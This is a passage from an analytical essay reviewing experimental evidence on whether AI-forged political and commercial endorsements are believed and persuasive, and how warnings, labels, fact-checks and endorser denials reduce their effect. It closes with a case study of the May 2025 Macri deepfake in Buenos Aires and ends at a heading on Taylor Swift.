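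An artificial character can still inspire some trust. In a study described in Michigan State University's *Why consumers connect with AI influencers*, people responded socially to an influencer they knew was AI-generated. Those who liked her, trusted her and felt understood by her were more willing to buy what she promoted. The study measured only immediate responses, and people already keen on the product may have warmed to her for that reason.

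The University of Florida's *Look Who's Talking* came closer to isolating the effect of being human. In four studies, participants read about an influencer's posts urging action on climate change. Every influencer was virtual or fictional, but the researchers presented some as human and others as AI-powered. Participants thought the supposed humans were more self-interested and more authentic. Since those humans didn't exist, participants were responding to the belief that a person was behind the posts.

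An invented person could satisfy that belief as well as a forged celebrity could, but has no past. Juan Mundel, one of the Michigan State researchers, notes that people may find it hard to judge the recommendations of a new AI influencer who has no story. A forger who uses a real cardiologist's face also borrows her professional history, and one who uses a celebrity's face also gets an audience that already pays attention to him. None of these studies compared a forged celebrity with an invented stranger whom viewers believed to be real, so we still don't know how much a famous name adds.

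### From buying to voting

A celebrity who sells books may not be able to win votes, but some of the differences between buying and voting matter less than they seem to. The average book club edition cost only $18.34, and voting costs no money. A shopper who believes a false endorsement loses what she paid, but a voter loses almost nothing personally because a single vote hardly ever decides an election, so she may have less reason to check whether the endorsement is real. Both choices are also private, although people are probably more likely to argue with their neighbours about a candidate than about golf balls.

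Payment matters more, because shoppers expect companies to pay endorsers, and a paid endorser will back some products she would otherwise have refused. In the earlier Bayesian example, the ordinary endorser raised a voter's belief from 0.50 to 0.75. If payment led her to back half of the bad candidates instead of a fifth, belief would rise to only 0.55. Garthwaite and Moore argue that if endorsements work even when the endorser is paid, they might also work in politics, where endorsers are usually unpaid. By this reasoning, studies of paid advertising could underestimate the effect of a forged political endorsement that people believed.

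Party loyalty has the opposite effect. Republicans and Democrats could both buy *Anna Karenina* without feeling they had changed sides, and people who disliked Winfrey had little reason to boycott the book. Shopping is therefore more like voting in a party primary or a non-partisan local election than voting in a presidential election.

Purchases are also easier to reverse than votes. A golfer who dislikes a new ball can go back to the old brand the next week, so sales over several months partly reflect the product's quality. A forged political endorsement only has to work until polling day. Sales in the first weeks after an endorsement are therefore the best guide to the effect of such a forgery, and studies of long-term sales may be of little use.

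Fake endorsements of investment offers and health products are most like the endorsements studied in consumer research. The audience expects a celebrity to be paid, the product is often unfamiliar, and party loyalty seldom matters. But a large investment is expensive and hard to reverse, so people will probably be more careful with it than with a novel. A health product can be cheap, but buyers may be unable to tell whether it works even after taking it, so the usual protection from disappointed customers is lost. The consumer evidence is a poor guide to vaccine endorsements wherever vaccines have become a partisan issue.

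A fraudulent seller also needs to persuade far fewer people than a candidate does. If a forged endorsement persuades one viewer in 10,000 to send $5,000, a million views will bring in $500,000. The same response rate would gain a candidate 100 votes, and even the largest experiments on endorsements could not detect an effect that small.

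## Experiments with forged political speech

A forged clip usually has to pass for real before it can change anyone's mind. Researchers have often tested whether people can recognise forgeries, and have also measured how the clips affect opinions of politicians. But most of these clips show a politician saying something disgraceful, so the results apply much better to attacks than to endorsements.

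### Whether people believe forgeries

In experiments, most people do little better than guess when telling deepfakes from genuine material. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, combined 56 papers covering 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5 percent (95 percent confidence interval 48.9 to 62.1), not clearly above the 50 percent expected from guessing. A separate calculation from odds ratios gave 39 percent, clearly below chance. People would score that low if they tended to assume that whatever they see is real.

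People can be much better at detecting forged speeches by famous politicians. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, tested 501 people on 32 speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Half of the speeches were fabricated, and each was randomly shown as a transcript, a sound recording, a silent video or a video with sound.

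| Medium | Accuracy in Diel and colleagues' meta-analysis (95% interval) | Accuracy in Groh and colleagues' experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 52% (37–66) | 57% |
| Image | 53% (42–65) | – |
| Audio | 62% (38–83) | 81% |
| Video | 57% (48–67) | 86% |

Groh and colleagues' participants had several advantages: they knew that half of the speeches were fake, learned after each answer whether they were right, and had probably heard both presidents speak many times. Accuracy fell to 64 percent when the videos were silent, so people evidently relied on the voice. People are therefore harder to fool with a copy of a famous voice than with a copy of a little-known official's voice.

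Voice cloning has weakened this defence. In another experiment, with 302 people, Groh and colleagues compared deepfakes that used an actor's voice with deepfakes that used a text-to-speech program trained on the presidents' voices. Participants recognised 83 percent of the acted fakes but only 72 percent of the cloned ones. The cloning program dates from 2023, so people would probably recognise fewer of the fakes made with current programs.

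People are also worse at spotting deepfakes when nobody has warned them. Groh and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which participants answered questions about how likeable some videos were before learning that they would have to judge whether the person shown was real. They were right 51 percent of the time. Amacher, Banner and colleagues at Utah Valley University (*Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, published June 2026) told 632 Americans that the research was about how short videos shape opinions, and asked only afterwards whether the video was real. Of those who watched a deepfake, 16.4 percent called it fake, 58.7 percent called it real, and a quarter were unsure. TechBuzz News (2026) reported this as an 84 percent chance of believing a deepfake, wrongly counting those who were unsure as believers.

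These viewers were reluctant to call any video fake, and only 19.3 percent of all answers about real and forged videos were "deepfake". If half of the participants saw real videos, about 22 percent of that half must have called them fake, slightly more than the share who recognised the forgeries. So the participants could not tell real videos from forged ones. Viewers who were very sure of their answers about a forgery were no more accurate. They were right 16 percent of the time and wrong 58 percent of the time, almost the same as everyone else.

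A deepfake's credibility also depends on what the speaker says. Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two experiments that Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger ran with 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020. In one, participants tried to tell real news clips from deepfakes. 21 percent recognised a deepfake of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89 percent recognised one of Trump announcing his resignation before the election. Lucas concluded that deepfakes of more controversial events are less credible, though the clips also differed in quality and setting.

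Most endorsements are more like the tax plan than the resignation, because politicians and celebrities often back candidates. An unexpected endorsement should persuade the people who believe it more than an ordinary one would, but it should also make more viewers suspect a fake, so a forger can't simply choose the most surprising speaker.

*Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025), a review of 22 studies, reports that in one study people were more likely to accept deepfakes of a politician as authentic if they considered him trustworthy, and less likely if they considered him dangerous. In another, people more readily believed deepfake news that agreed with their views. A forged endorsement shows someone the audience trusts, often saying something the audience is glad to hear, so average detection rates may overstate how often the speaker's admirers would recognize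 it as fake.

### Whether forgeries change attitudes

For *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), Gillian Murphy and colleagues asked a first-year student to make the most convincing political deepfakes he could with easily available online tools. The 443 participants, all living in Ireland, each saw one invented scandal about either the deputy prime minister, Simon Harris, or an opposition leader, Mary Lou McDonald. For comparison, they also saw a true story about the other politician. The scandal appeared as text, audio or video, and the student made one version with a paid service that produced a better likeness.

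*Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that 6 percent of those who read the scandal as text falsely remembered the event, compared with 14 percent for the audio and video versions and 25 percent for the paid version. The paid version also lowered people's willingness to vote for Harris by 23 percent, and the audio version by 31 percent. The study's abstract gives a smaller reduction, of up to 20 percent. The deepfakes of McDonald had no effect on voting intentions.

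These percentages seem to describe how strongly people agreed that they would vote for Harris, so they don't mean that he would lose a fifth or a third of his votes. The groups were also small. There were two politicians and four versions of each scandal, so each combination had about 55 people if the researchers divided participants evenly. Chance could easily explain why the audio appeared to harm Harris more than the better video did. It is also unclear whether McDonald was unaffected or the study missed a moderate effect.

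When the researchers asked at the end which stories were false, more than three quarters of participants picked out the fake, though a third also called a true story fake. A follow-up with 300 people a week later found no lasting change in beliefs or memories. By then the researchers had explained which story was invented, so this is some evidence against a sleeper effect after a thorough correction. We can't infer from it what happens when people never see a correction, or see one only in passing.

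In a 2020 Dutch experiment included in Ching and colleagues' review, Tom Dobber and colleagues showed some of their 278 participants a deepfake of a politician making a disrespectful remark. Opinions of the politician fell, but opinions of his party fell only in a small group of voters whom the clip was tailored to offend. An endorsement has to change opinions of something other than the speaker, as the deepfake did in that small group.

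Barari, Lucas and Munger also found limited damage in their other 2020 experiment, which placed an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, in a simulated Facebook news feed. The deepfake made people view Warren more negatively, but not significantly more so than an ordinary campaign attack ad.

Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found stronger effects in an experiment with 2,085 participants. Fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially worsened participants' attitudes towards an innocent politician and changed how they intended to vote. Because the experiment used several different scandals, its result depends less on the peculiarities of any one clip than the Irish and Dutch results do.

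Pooled experiments don't settle how much a forgery changes support for a candidate. Kang and Valadez (2025), in *Deepfakes’ Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact*, combined 24 experiments with 20,685 people from 10 countries, but the outcomes were credibility, emotion and willingness to share. UT San Antonio's *Feeling more and believing less* reports that deepfakes consistently aroused stronger emotions than ordinary video or text but did not always deceive people. Kang wants researchers to study voting and financial decisions next. They have little such work to build on, since none of the 22 studies in Ching and colleagues' review recorded real behaviour or followed participants over time.

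### Whether video adds anything to text

The 2020 American experiments gave no evidence that forged videos are more convincing than forged audio or text, even though a video looks like proof in a way that a written quotation doesn't. The invented Warren scandal deceived 42 percent of people as a video, 44 percent as audio and 42 percent as text.

Ching and colleagues found only six studies that compared deepfakes with text or photographs. In two of them, people rated the deepfakes as more vivid and credible. The other four found no clear advantage in credibility or in creating false memories. In one of these, *Face/Off*, people either watched deepfake clips of nonexistent film remakes or read descriptions of the remakes, and the descriptions created false memories just as well. The researchers suggest that reading a description makes people imagine the scene, which may make it feel like a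 memory. They cite an earlier experiment about a childhood balloon ride that never happened, in which 80 percent of people "remembered" the ride after reading a story about it, compared with 50 percent after seeing a doctored photograph.

Dan, by contrast, found that fake scandals presented only as text did not cause the damage that the videos did. The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that video adds more credibility to some claims than to others. An accusation of corruption needs evidence, and a video seems to supply it. A singer's support for a candidate is ordinary news, and many people would accept it from a written report. The experiments on party endorsements fit this explanation. Cohen's students followed their party's position on welfare after reading an invented newspaper report, without seeing or hearing a politician.

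Dan also found that fake videos made with conventional editing did as much damage as deepfakes. This suggests that AI may mainly make forgeries cheaper and easier to produce, at least when ordinary editing could achieve the same result. Conventional editing is less useful when no footage exists of the speaker saying anything close to what the forger wants.

Video can also help viewers spot a forgery. Groh and colleagues' participants were much more accurate with sound and pictures than with a transcript, because they could judge how the president spoke as well as what he said. A poorly made video may therefore convince fewer people than a written quotation. A very good video lacks these clues but still looks like proof, so the advantage of video over text should grow as the technology improves.

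So far the pooled evidence suggests that AI-generated text is more persuasive than visual misinformation such as deepfakes. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific consortium based in Switzerland, analysed 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, more recent studies find people more sceptical of visual misinformation, including deepfakes, and more inclined to believe AI-generated text. Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), who both work with the panel, conclude in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* that text is the most immediate and persuasive risk.

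This trend is hard to interpret, because studies from different years used different stories, participants and forgeries. Valenzuela and Herasimenka acknowledge that research takes years while generative AI changes in months, so growing scepticism in the studies may reflect experience with clumsy fakes. The analysis also covers false text in general, which persuades through its arguments and apparent facts, whereas a forged endorsement may consist of only a sentence and a famous name. Even so, the results give no reason to treat a fabricated quotation as harmless just because it has no video or audio.

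### Forged speakers who argue for something

The Utah Valley experiment comes closer to testing an endorsement, because its speakers argued for or against a proposal rather than incriminating themselves. Amacher and colleagues invented a ballot measure on federal housing assistance and asked participants how they would vote. Participants then watched one of four videos, in which a real or forged speaker argued for or against the measure, and answered again. The team made the forgeries by having two researchers recite the same script and using AI to replace one person's face and voice with the other's, according to TechBuzz News.

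The real and forged videos produced no statistically significant difference in how much opinions changed, and Amacher and colleagues concluded that deepfakes influence voters "just as effectively as real media". The sample was too small to support this conclusion. With about 158 people per video, a simple comparison of two groups would reliably detect only differences of about 16 percentage points or more, or about 11 points if the researchers combined the videos for and against the measure.

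The comparison is more precise than this simple calculation suggests, because each person also gave an answer before the video. But Amacher and colleagues give no confidence interval, so readers can't tell how large a difference would be consistent with the data.

The study's measure of change is a more serious problem because it ignores direction. Someone who moved two steps towards voting yes counted the same as someone who moved two steps towards voting no. If a video won over ten people and put off ten others, the average change would look substantial even though overall support had not moved. Some people also give a different answer when they hear the same question twice. Every group watched a video, so the researchers couldn't subtract this inconsistency, and the real and forged videos could have produced equal scores without persuading anyone.

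The experiment provides some evidence that a face swap doesn't weaken a message. Viewers rated the forged speakers about as trustworthy, knowledgeable and persuasive as the real ones. But the audience didn't know any of the speakers, so the forgeries didn't benefit from anyone's reputation.

Wack and Parry (2025), in *Synthetic Diversity*, tested whether a forger can exploit people's trust in their own ethnic group. A movement for Western Cape independence in South Africa draws its support mainly from White residents, and some of its organisations have used AI to create non-White supporters for their advertisements. Wack and Parry remade one of these advertisements with three computer-generated men, one appearing White, one Black and one Coloured (an official category in South Africa), who all spoke the same words.

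The analysis covers 875 residents of the province, of whom 130 saw no video. Participants rated their warmth towards the movement from 0 to 100 and guessed how many of every 100 residents would vote for independence. Among those who saw no video, Black participants gave an average warmth of 31 and White participants 65, so ratings had plenty of room to change.

Across everyone who saw a video, an avatar of the viewer's own ethnicity had no significant effect on warmth (P = 0.437) or on guesses about other people (P = 0.268). Among Black participants, a Black avatar significantly raised guesses about other people (P = 0.028), by roughly 7 residents in every 100 when converted from Wack and Parry's standardised figures. Black participants' own warmth rose by a similar amount, but the 95 percent interval runs from about −1 to 15 points.

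According to the study's abstract, speakers of the viewer's own ethnicity were more effective at mobilising both personal support and perceptions of wider support. The effect was statistically significant only for perceptions of wider support among Black participants, and this was the only significant result among six main comparisons. If those comparisons were independent and the avatars had no effect, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about one in four.

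The finding deserves a larger test, though, because a movement that looks popular may attract supporters later. It also did not depend on fooling people completely, since half of the videos carried a note that AI had made them, and participants on average thought AI involvement fairly likely. The speakers again had no public history, so these advertisements are not synthetic endorsements, and the result doesn't show what a forged endorsement from a bishop or party leader would add.

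In *Measuring the Effects of Deepfakes on Voting*, Peloquin-Skulski, Feizi and colleagues designed an experiment using forged praise from a public figure whom participants already like. They planned to show voters an American president's endorsement of a candidate as text, an image or a video, with AI-generated pictures of both men, and to compare their responses with those of a control group. They expected video to have the largest effect and text the smallest, and they expected an endorsement from a voter's own party to help the candidate. Their slides do not report results for these hypotheses.

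*Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), a study of how people spot deepfake videos, included a forged endorsement in which Jeremy Corbyn backs Boris Johnson for prime minister, the counterpart of the clip in which Johnson backs Corbyn. To test whether the Corbyn clip persuades people, a study would also need to compare what viewers and non-viewers thought of Johnson.

A forged endorsement can backfire when viewers know it is fake. Ching and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants watched deepfakes of people they were told had died, speaking in support of causes related to their deaths. The participants found the videos disrespectful and supported the causes less. They couldn't have mistaken the videos for genuine recordings, so the result doesn't apply to forged endorsements that viewers believe.

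Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* found that positive deepfakes called "fanfakes" are surprisingly common outside the laboratory. They show favoured politicians as superheroes, angels or historical figures. Viewers don't mistake them for real recordings, but fanfakes may make supporters more enthusiastic.

### From attacks to endorsements

An attack clip gives viewers striking new information about the person in it. People tend to give bad information about someone more weight than good information, and they remember it well. An endorsement is usually milder, because it shows only that a person they like thinks well of someone else. Even viewers who believe the endorsement may already have strong views of the candidate, and a scandal is more likely to change those views than another endorsement is.

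PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an American and Dutch experiment by Hameleers and colleagues in which deepfakes harmed politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised they were fake. A forged endorsement is less likely to sway viewers who recognise it as fake, unless liking the endorser is enough to persuade them. They may even think worse of the candidate if they suspect his campaign made it.

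The difference matters for the total effect, which is

(share who believe × effect on believers) + (share who don't × effect on the others)

Two forgeries that are equally believable, and equally powerful among believers, can have very different overall effects because people who don't believe them may react differently. In a hypothetical example, 60 percent of viewers believe each clip. An attack that lowers a politician's support by 3 percentage points among believers and 2 points among everyone else lowers it by 2.6 points overall. An endorsement that raises a candidate's support by 3 points among believers and has no effect on the others raises it by 1.8 points overall. If the endorsement instead lowers support among the others by 2 points, the overall gain is only 1.0 point.

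Experiments that use forged attacks may understate the danger of forgeries, because partisans resist scandals about their own side. Lucas and his colleagues found that they resist genuine news as well as fakes. Half of Republicans but only a fifth of Democrats believed a real recording of Barack Obama that appeared to show him hinting at a deal with Russia's president. Democrats would not have the same reason to doubt a forged recording of Obama endorsing a Democrat.

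Partisanship may also protect people from some unexpected endorsements. Only 58 percent of Democrats recognised that a clip of Trump urging caution about COVID-19 was genuine, compared with 81 percent of Republicans. Democrats apparently found it hard to believe that he would say something they agreed with. They might also disbelieve a forged clip of Trump praising a Democratic policy.

Experiments with attacks are therefore more useful for estimating how many people believe a forgery than how much it changes their views. Studies of genuine endorsements are a better guide to its effect on people who believe it.

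## Experiments on labels, warnings and corrections

A warning comes before someone sees a forged clip, a label appears with it, and a correction or denial follows. Warnings and labels reach viewers before they have formed an opinion, but someone must already have identified the forgery, unless the warning is only a general one that deepfakes exist. A correction can wait until the forgery is known, but it has to reach the people who saw the clip and undo its effect on them.

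### Warnings before the clip

General warnings do little to help people recognise a deepfake. Hedrih (2024), in *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings*, describes a British experiment in which 21.6 percent of participants picked out the deepfake from five videos, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, compared a general warning with one about the specific video. In the largest of their three experiments, 275 Americans saw what looked like secret footage of a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting he took a bribe. Some saw an actor's real performance and others saw a version with another man's face swapped in. A control group saw footage in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words. Participants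 then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

| Warning before the video | Guilt rating after the deepfake | Guilt rating after the real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| This video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The control group's average was −0.29. The specific warning therefore cut the deepfake's effect from 2.43 points to 0.91, a little over 60 percent, though this figure is rough because each group had fewer than 50 people. The general warning lowered guilt ratings about as much but didn't make people more likely to call the video a deepfake. It also weakened the effect of the real video. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings because such warnings may make people cynical about all footage.

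Many people who accepted the warning still used the video as evidence. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the warning and the deepfake agreed that it was fake, and 54 percent of those 52 still judged Carter guilty because of what he said in it. In the control group, 12 percent judged him guilty on the basis of the video they saw. A later experiment, with an AI-generated vegan influencer who confessed to eating meat, had a similar result.

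This may be less irrational than it looks. The researchers grouped "maybe" answers with "definitely" answers, so some people counted as accepting the warning may have thought the confession only slightly more likely to be fake than real. Carter was also a character in a story, and participants knew almost nothing else about him. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that people may have treated the confession as part of the plot. People watching a forged clip of an archbishop could compare it with what they already know about him.

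*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a trusted figure. In its second experiment, 1,250 people in Britain read about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake in which a woman said she had seen a local politician at the wheel. A voiceover introduced her either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. A warning that the video was probably fake lowered ratings of the politician's guilt in both cases, but much more when she was introduced as a doctor, because her reputation had made the accusation more persuasive to begin with.

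Warned participants still thought the politician guiltier than people who had seen no video. Spearing and colleagues suggest that rejecting the accusation leaves the crash without a culprit, and that people fall back on the false account to fill the gap. Rejecting a forged endorsement seldom leaves such a gap, because nobody needs an explanation for why a doctor said nothing about a candidate. A warning might therefore work better against an endorsement than against an accusation. But it might work less well outside the laboratory, since these participants had to look at the warning for at least five seconds.

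### Labels on the clip

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on misleading AI-generated images that had actually circulated. In two experiments, 7,579 Americans each saw a post with one of these images, some of which showed a celebrity, politician or religious leader. Labels lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other.

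The wording of the labels made some difference. In the first experiment, labelling the image as AI-generated lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for labelling it as manipulated. In the second, a label saying that the image was made with AI and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. Such a label on a forged endorsement would therefore do more to reduce belief in it than to stop people sharing it.

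People also have to remember the label. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024) showed 204 people about 50 short clips of Joe Biden, each labelled as real or as a deepfake, and then asked them which statements came from real clips and which from deepfakes. Participants correctly identified 93.8 percent of the fake clips and 84.2 percent of the real ones. They answered soon after watching, so the experiment doesn't rule out a sleeper effect weeks later. Participants who disliked Biden remembered the labels better, which is discouraging because forged endorsements are aimed at people who like the speaker.

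### Fact-checks after the clip

In *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), Michael Hameleers and colleagues compared advice given before a video with a correction given after it. In 2021 they showed more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults either a genuine political speech or a deepfake. In the American deepfake, the Democratic leader Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. In the Dutch one, the moderate Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma gave an anti-immigrant speech. Some participants read tips for spotting fabricated news before the video, and others read a point-by-point fact-check straight after it. The researchers questioned participants again two and five days later.

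*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports that both politicians lost standing even though many viewers doubted the deepfakes. The fact-checks further lowered belief in the videos but did not repair the damage to the politicians' reputations, and the tips had almost no effect. Seeing the video twice made the damage worse among Americans. Most of the damage had faded in both countries by the end of the week.

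Dan, by contrast, found that a journalistic fact-check substantially reduced or even eliminated the damage from fake scandal videos. The content of the corrections may explain part of the difference. Hameleers and colleagues' fact-checks refuted the statements in the speeches, and learning that a claim about immigrants is false doesn't show that Buma never made it. But the same fact-checks also made people doubt the videos, so this can't be the whole explanation. A correction to a forged endorsement should still say that the endorser never gave it, because an article about the candidate's poor record wouldn't show that the endorsement was fake.

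The Pelosi video was close to a forged endorsement, since it seemed to show a party leader backing a cause. It didn't make Americans more sympathetic to the riot, and the people who had liked Pelosi most lost the most respect for her. The loyalty account predicts this loss of respect when a leader appears to side with opponents. However, many viewers doubted the clip, and few forgers would choose such an implausible message.

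### Arguments and testimonials

Labelling a message as AI-generated does not always make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write messages supporting four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They showed one message to each of 1,601 Americans. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest were not told who wrote it.

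On average, support for the policy rose by 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI label changed this rise by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a 95 percent interval from −1.73 to 1.96. If the label reduced the effect at all, it probably did so by less than a fifth. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6 percent believed it, so most people hadn't overlooked it.

This result may not hold for endorsements. Readers can judge an argument, such as that a drug costs half as much in Canada, regardless of who wrote it. A testimonial's only evidence is that a particular person approves of something, so if that person never did, the viewer has no reason to be persuaded. Gallegos and colleagues expect labels to matter more for messages that sound more human and rely less on evidence. They asked GPT-4o to use expert endorsement as well as evidence, but their label disclosed only who wrote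 the message, not that an expert's support was invented.

Real audiences don't separate the two neatly. Carter's confession and the doctor's accusation were both testimonials, supported only by the speaker's word, yet warnings removed only part of their effect. Many endorsements also include an argument. A viewer who learns that a cardiologist's recommendation is forged may still remember her explanation of how the drug works and find it convincing.

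An "AI-generated" label also does not show whether the endorser agreed, since celebrities can license their digital likenesses. In the earlier Bayesian example, a genuine endorsement from the ordinary endorser raised belief in a candidate from 0.50 to 0.75, and a clip known to be forged lowered it to 0.33. If a viewer sees the label and thinks there is an even chance that the endorser authorised the clip, her belief should be halfway between the two, at 0.54, so the labelled forgery would still help the candidate slightly. A label saying that the endorser never gave the endorsement would lower her belief to 0.33.

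### Disclosure in advertisements

Advertising experiments come closest to testing this reasoning, because many advertisements contain little besides a person who seems to like the product. Karpinska-Krakowiak and Eisend (2024), in *Realistic Portrayals of Untrue Information*, ran three studies of deepfaked advertisements. Consumers recognised them as synthetic only when they were clearly told. A simple notice that the original had been altered didn't make the people in the advertisement look less real. A longer notice explaining what the alteration meant for the advertisement and the consumer made the content seem less factual, though the portrayal looked just as realistic. The longer notice may be enough for an endorsement, since a viewer can find a clip lifelike and still understand that the endorsement never happened.

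*Examining Consumer Appraisals of Deepfake Advertising and Disclosure* (Whittaker, Mulcahy and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people judged high-quality deepfake advertisements much as they judged the originals. Disclosure could make an advertisement more or less effective, and its timing mattered. Disclosure would be unlikely to help an advertisement if viewers were relying on the endorser's word, but it might help if they enjoyed the deepfake as entertainment.

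Neither paper's abstract identifies the endorser as a known figure or reports a change in purchase intention. Powers, Johnson and Killian measured purchase intention in an experiment with 318 people in the United States and India. Telling people that the speaker in a marketing video was a synthetic avatar made them less willing to buy, apparently because they trusted the speaker less. The drop was larger among women and people with higher incomes. The overall result fits the idea that a testimonial depends on its speaker, unlike the policy arguments in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment. But Powers and colleagues describe the speaker only as an avatar, so their experiment doesn't show how shoppers would respond if they learned that an actor they admire never recommended the product.

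Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) reports that AI labels on political ads may reduce support for the candidates who run them. Brennen, one of the researchers, suggested that people already rated the other party's candidates so low that those ratings could hardly fall further. If so, a label would reduce support most among voters in the candidate's own party, who are also the people most likely to be persuaded by a forged endorsement from their party's leader.

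### The endorser's own denial

A politician accused of taking a bribe would probably deny it whether or not he took it, so his denial tells voters little. A denial from a public figure whose endorsement was faked tells them much more, because she is the best authority on whom she supports. Even a viewer who thinks the clip is genuine learns from her denial that she doesn't back the candidate now. She can also endorse the opponent.

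No experiment seems to have shown people a forged endorsement and then the endorser's truthful denial. The nearest evidence concerns false claims that real material is fake. Schiff and colleagues found these less believable when they were about video than about text. Even so, Clark and Lewandowsky's specific warning, which falsely called a real video fake, lowered the guilt rating for that video from 2.18 to 1.29. A true denial from the person in the clip ought to work at least as well as that anonymous notice. However, viewers may have trusted the notice because it seemed to come from the platform and not from someone with an interest in the matter.

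Real cases are hard to interpret. In March 2022 a deepfake showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his people to surrender, and he dismissed it as a "childish provocation". The video fooled few people, but Clark and Lewandowsky attribute this mainly to its poor quality, so the episode is weak evidence of how well his denial worked.

A denial also has to reach the people who saw the forgery. The effect that remains is

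original effect × (1 − share of viewers reached × share of the effect removed)

If a forgery raises support by 3 percentage points among its viewers, and a denial reaches 60 percent of them and removes 80 percent of the effect on those it reaches, about 1.6 points of the gain remain. A perfectly convincing denial with the same reach would still leave 1.2 points.

Celebrities have an advantage in correcting forgeries because they can address the same followers the forger wanted to deceive, as Taylor Swift did when she responded publicly to forged images. Followers in the Indonesian vaccination campaign also responded more to messages in a celebrity's own voice, so a denial in the endorser's own words should spread further than a fact-checker's report. A local cardiologist may have no such audience and would have to depend on platforms, journalists or a court order like the one about the Macri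 video.

Some followers will reject even a genuine denial. When Donald Trump conceded the 2020 election in a video in January 2021, some of his supporters suggested that the video was a deepfake. A trusted figure can reduce this doubt by repeating the denial live or in several places, but has very little time to do so if a forger releases a clip on the eve of a vote.

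## Recorded cases of forged endorsements

The Macri video in Buenos Aires left almost no time for a denial. It spread on X on the night of 17 May 2025, during Argentina's legal ban on campaigning and hours before the city voted for half of its 60 legislators. Unlike experiments, cases like this can show who forges endorsements, when they release them and how fast the supposed endorser responds, but they are much worse evidence of whether anyone changed their vote.

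### Buenos Aires, May 2025

In the clip, a forged Macri said he was withdrawing Silvia Lospennato, the candidate of his centre-right party, PRO, to stop the Peronist left from winning. He asked people to vote instead for Manuel Adorni, President Javier Milei's spokesman and the candidate of Milei's party. In a companion clip, a forged Lospennato stepped down and also backed Adorni, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Mauricio Macri denounces deepfake AI videos spread by pro-Milei trolls*.

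*Milei, Macri exchange insults as fake AI video angers PRO* (Buenos Aires Times, 2025) describes a low-quality clip with a stiff, unnatural voice, but people shared it widely before fact-checkers flagged it. The Tribunal Electoral confirmed that nine accounts on X had posted it. One belonged to Daniel Parisini, a streamer whom the Buenos Aires Herald describes as part of the government's communications team. Milei's party denied involvement, and Adorni replied that fake videos of him had circulated as well.

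PRO's electoral alliance complained to the tribunal at 22:57, and three judges had signed an order by 02:49. The order gave X two hours from notification to delete the posts, though the alliance had to deliver it to X. The judges relied on Lospennato still being a candidate and on Macri's denial, which he had already posted from his verified account, and didn't wait for a technical analysis. They wrote that the clip "could" affect voters' free and informed choice, but did not find that it had.

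*Javier Milei's party comes first in Buenos Aires election upset* (Skopeliti, 2025) reported that Adorni won with 30.1 percent of the vote, the Peronists came second with 27.4 percent and Lospennato finished third with 15.9 percent. PRO lost a city it used to dominate, while Milei's party more than doubled its 2023 share. A video from the last night of the campaign can't explain most of a change that large.

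A smaller effect is harder to exclude. To decide who came first by moving voters from Lospennato to Adorni, the clip would have needed to move about 36,000 of the roughly 1.3 million people who voted, or 2.7 percent. Lospennato received roughly 210,000 votes, so that is about one in seven of the people who would otherwise have voted for her. That seems unlikely for a clumsy video that Macri denied within hours, but the vote totals don't rule it out. Nobody knows how many of the city's voters saw the clip, or how they would have voted without it. It may even have helped Lospennato, who urged people to answer the liars with their votes.

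The clip also combined Macri's forged endorsement with a false claim that Lospennato had withdrawn. A PRO supporter who believed that claim would have needed another candidate whatever she thought of Macri's advice, so even a perfect measurement of the clip's effect would overstate the effect of the endorsement alone. The tribunal ordered the posts removed because of the false withdrawal claim, not the endorsement. Similar clips circulated before Argentina's national legislative election that October.

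### Taylor Swift and the 2024 presidential election

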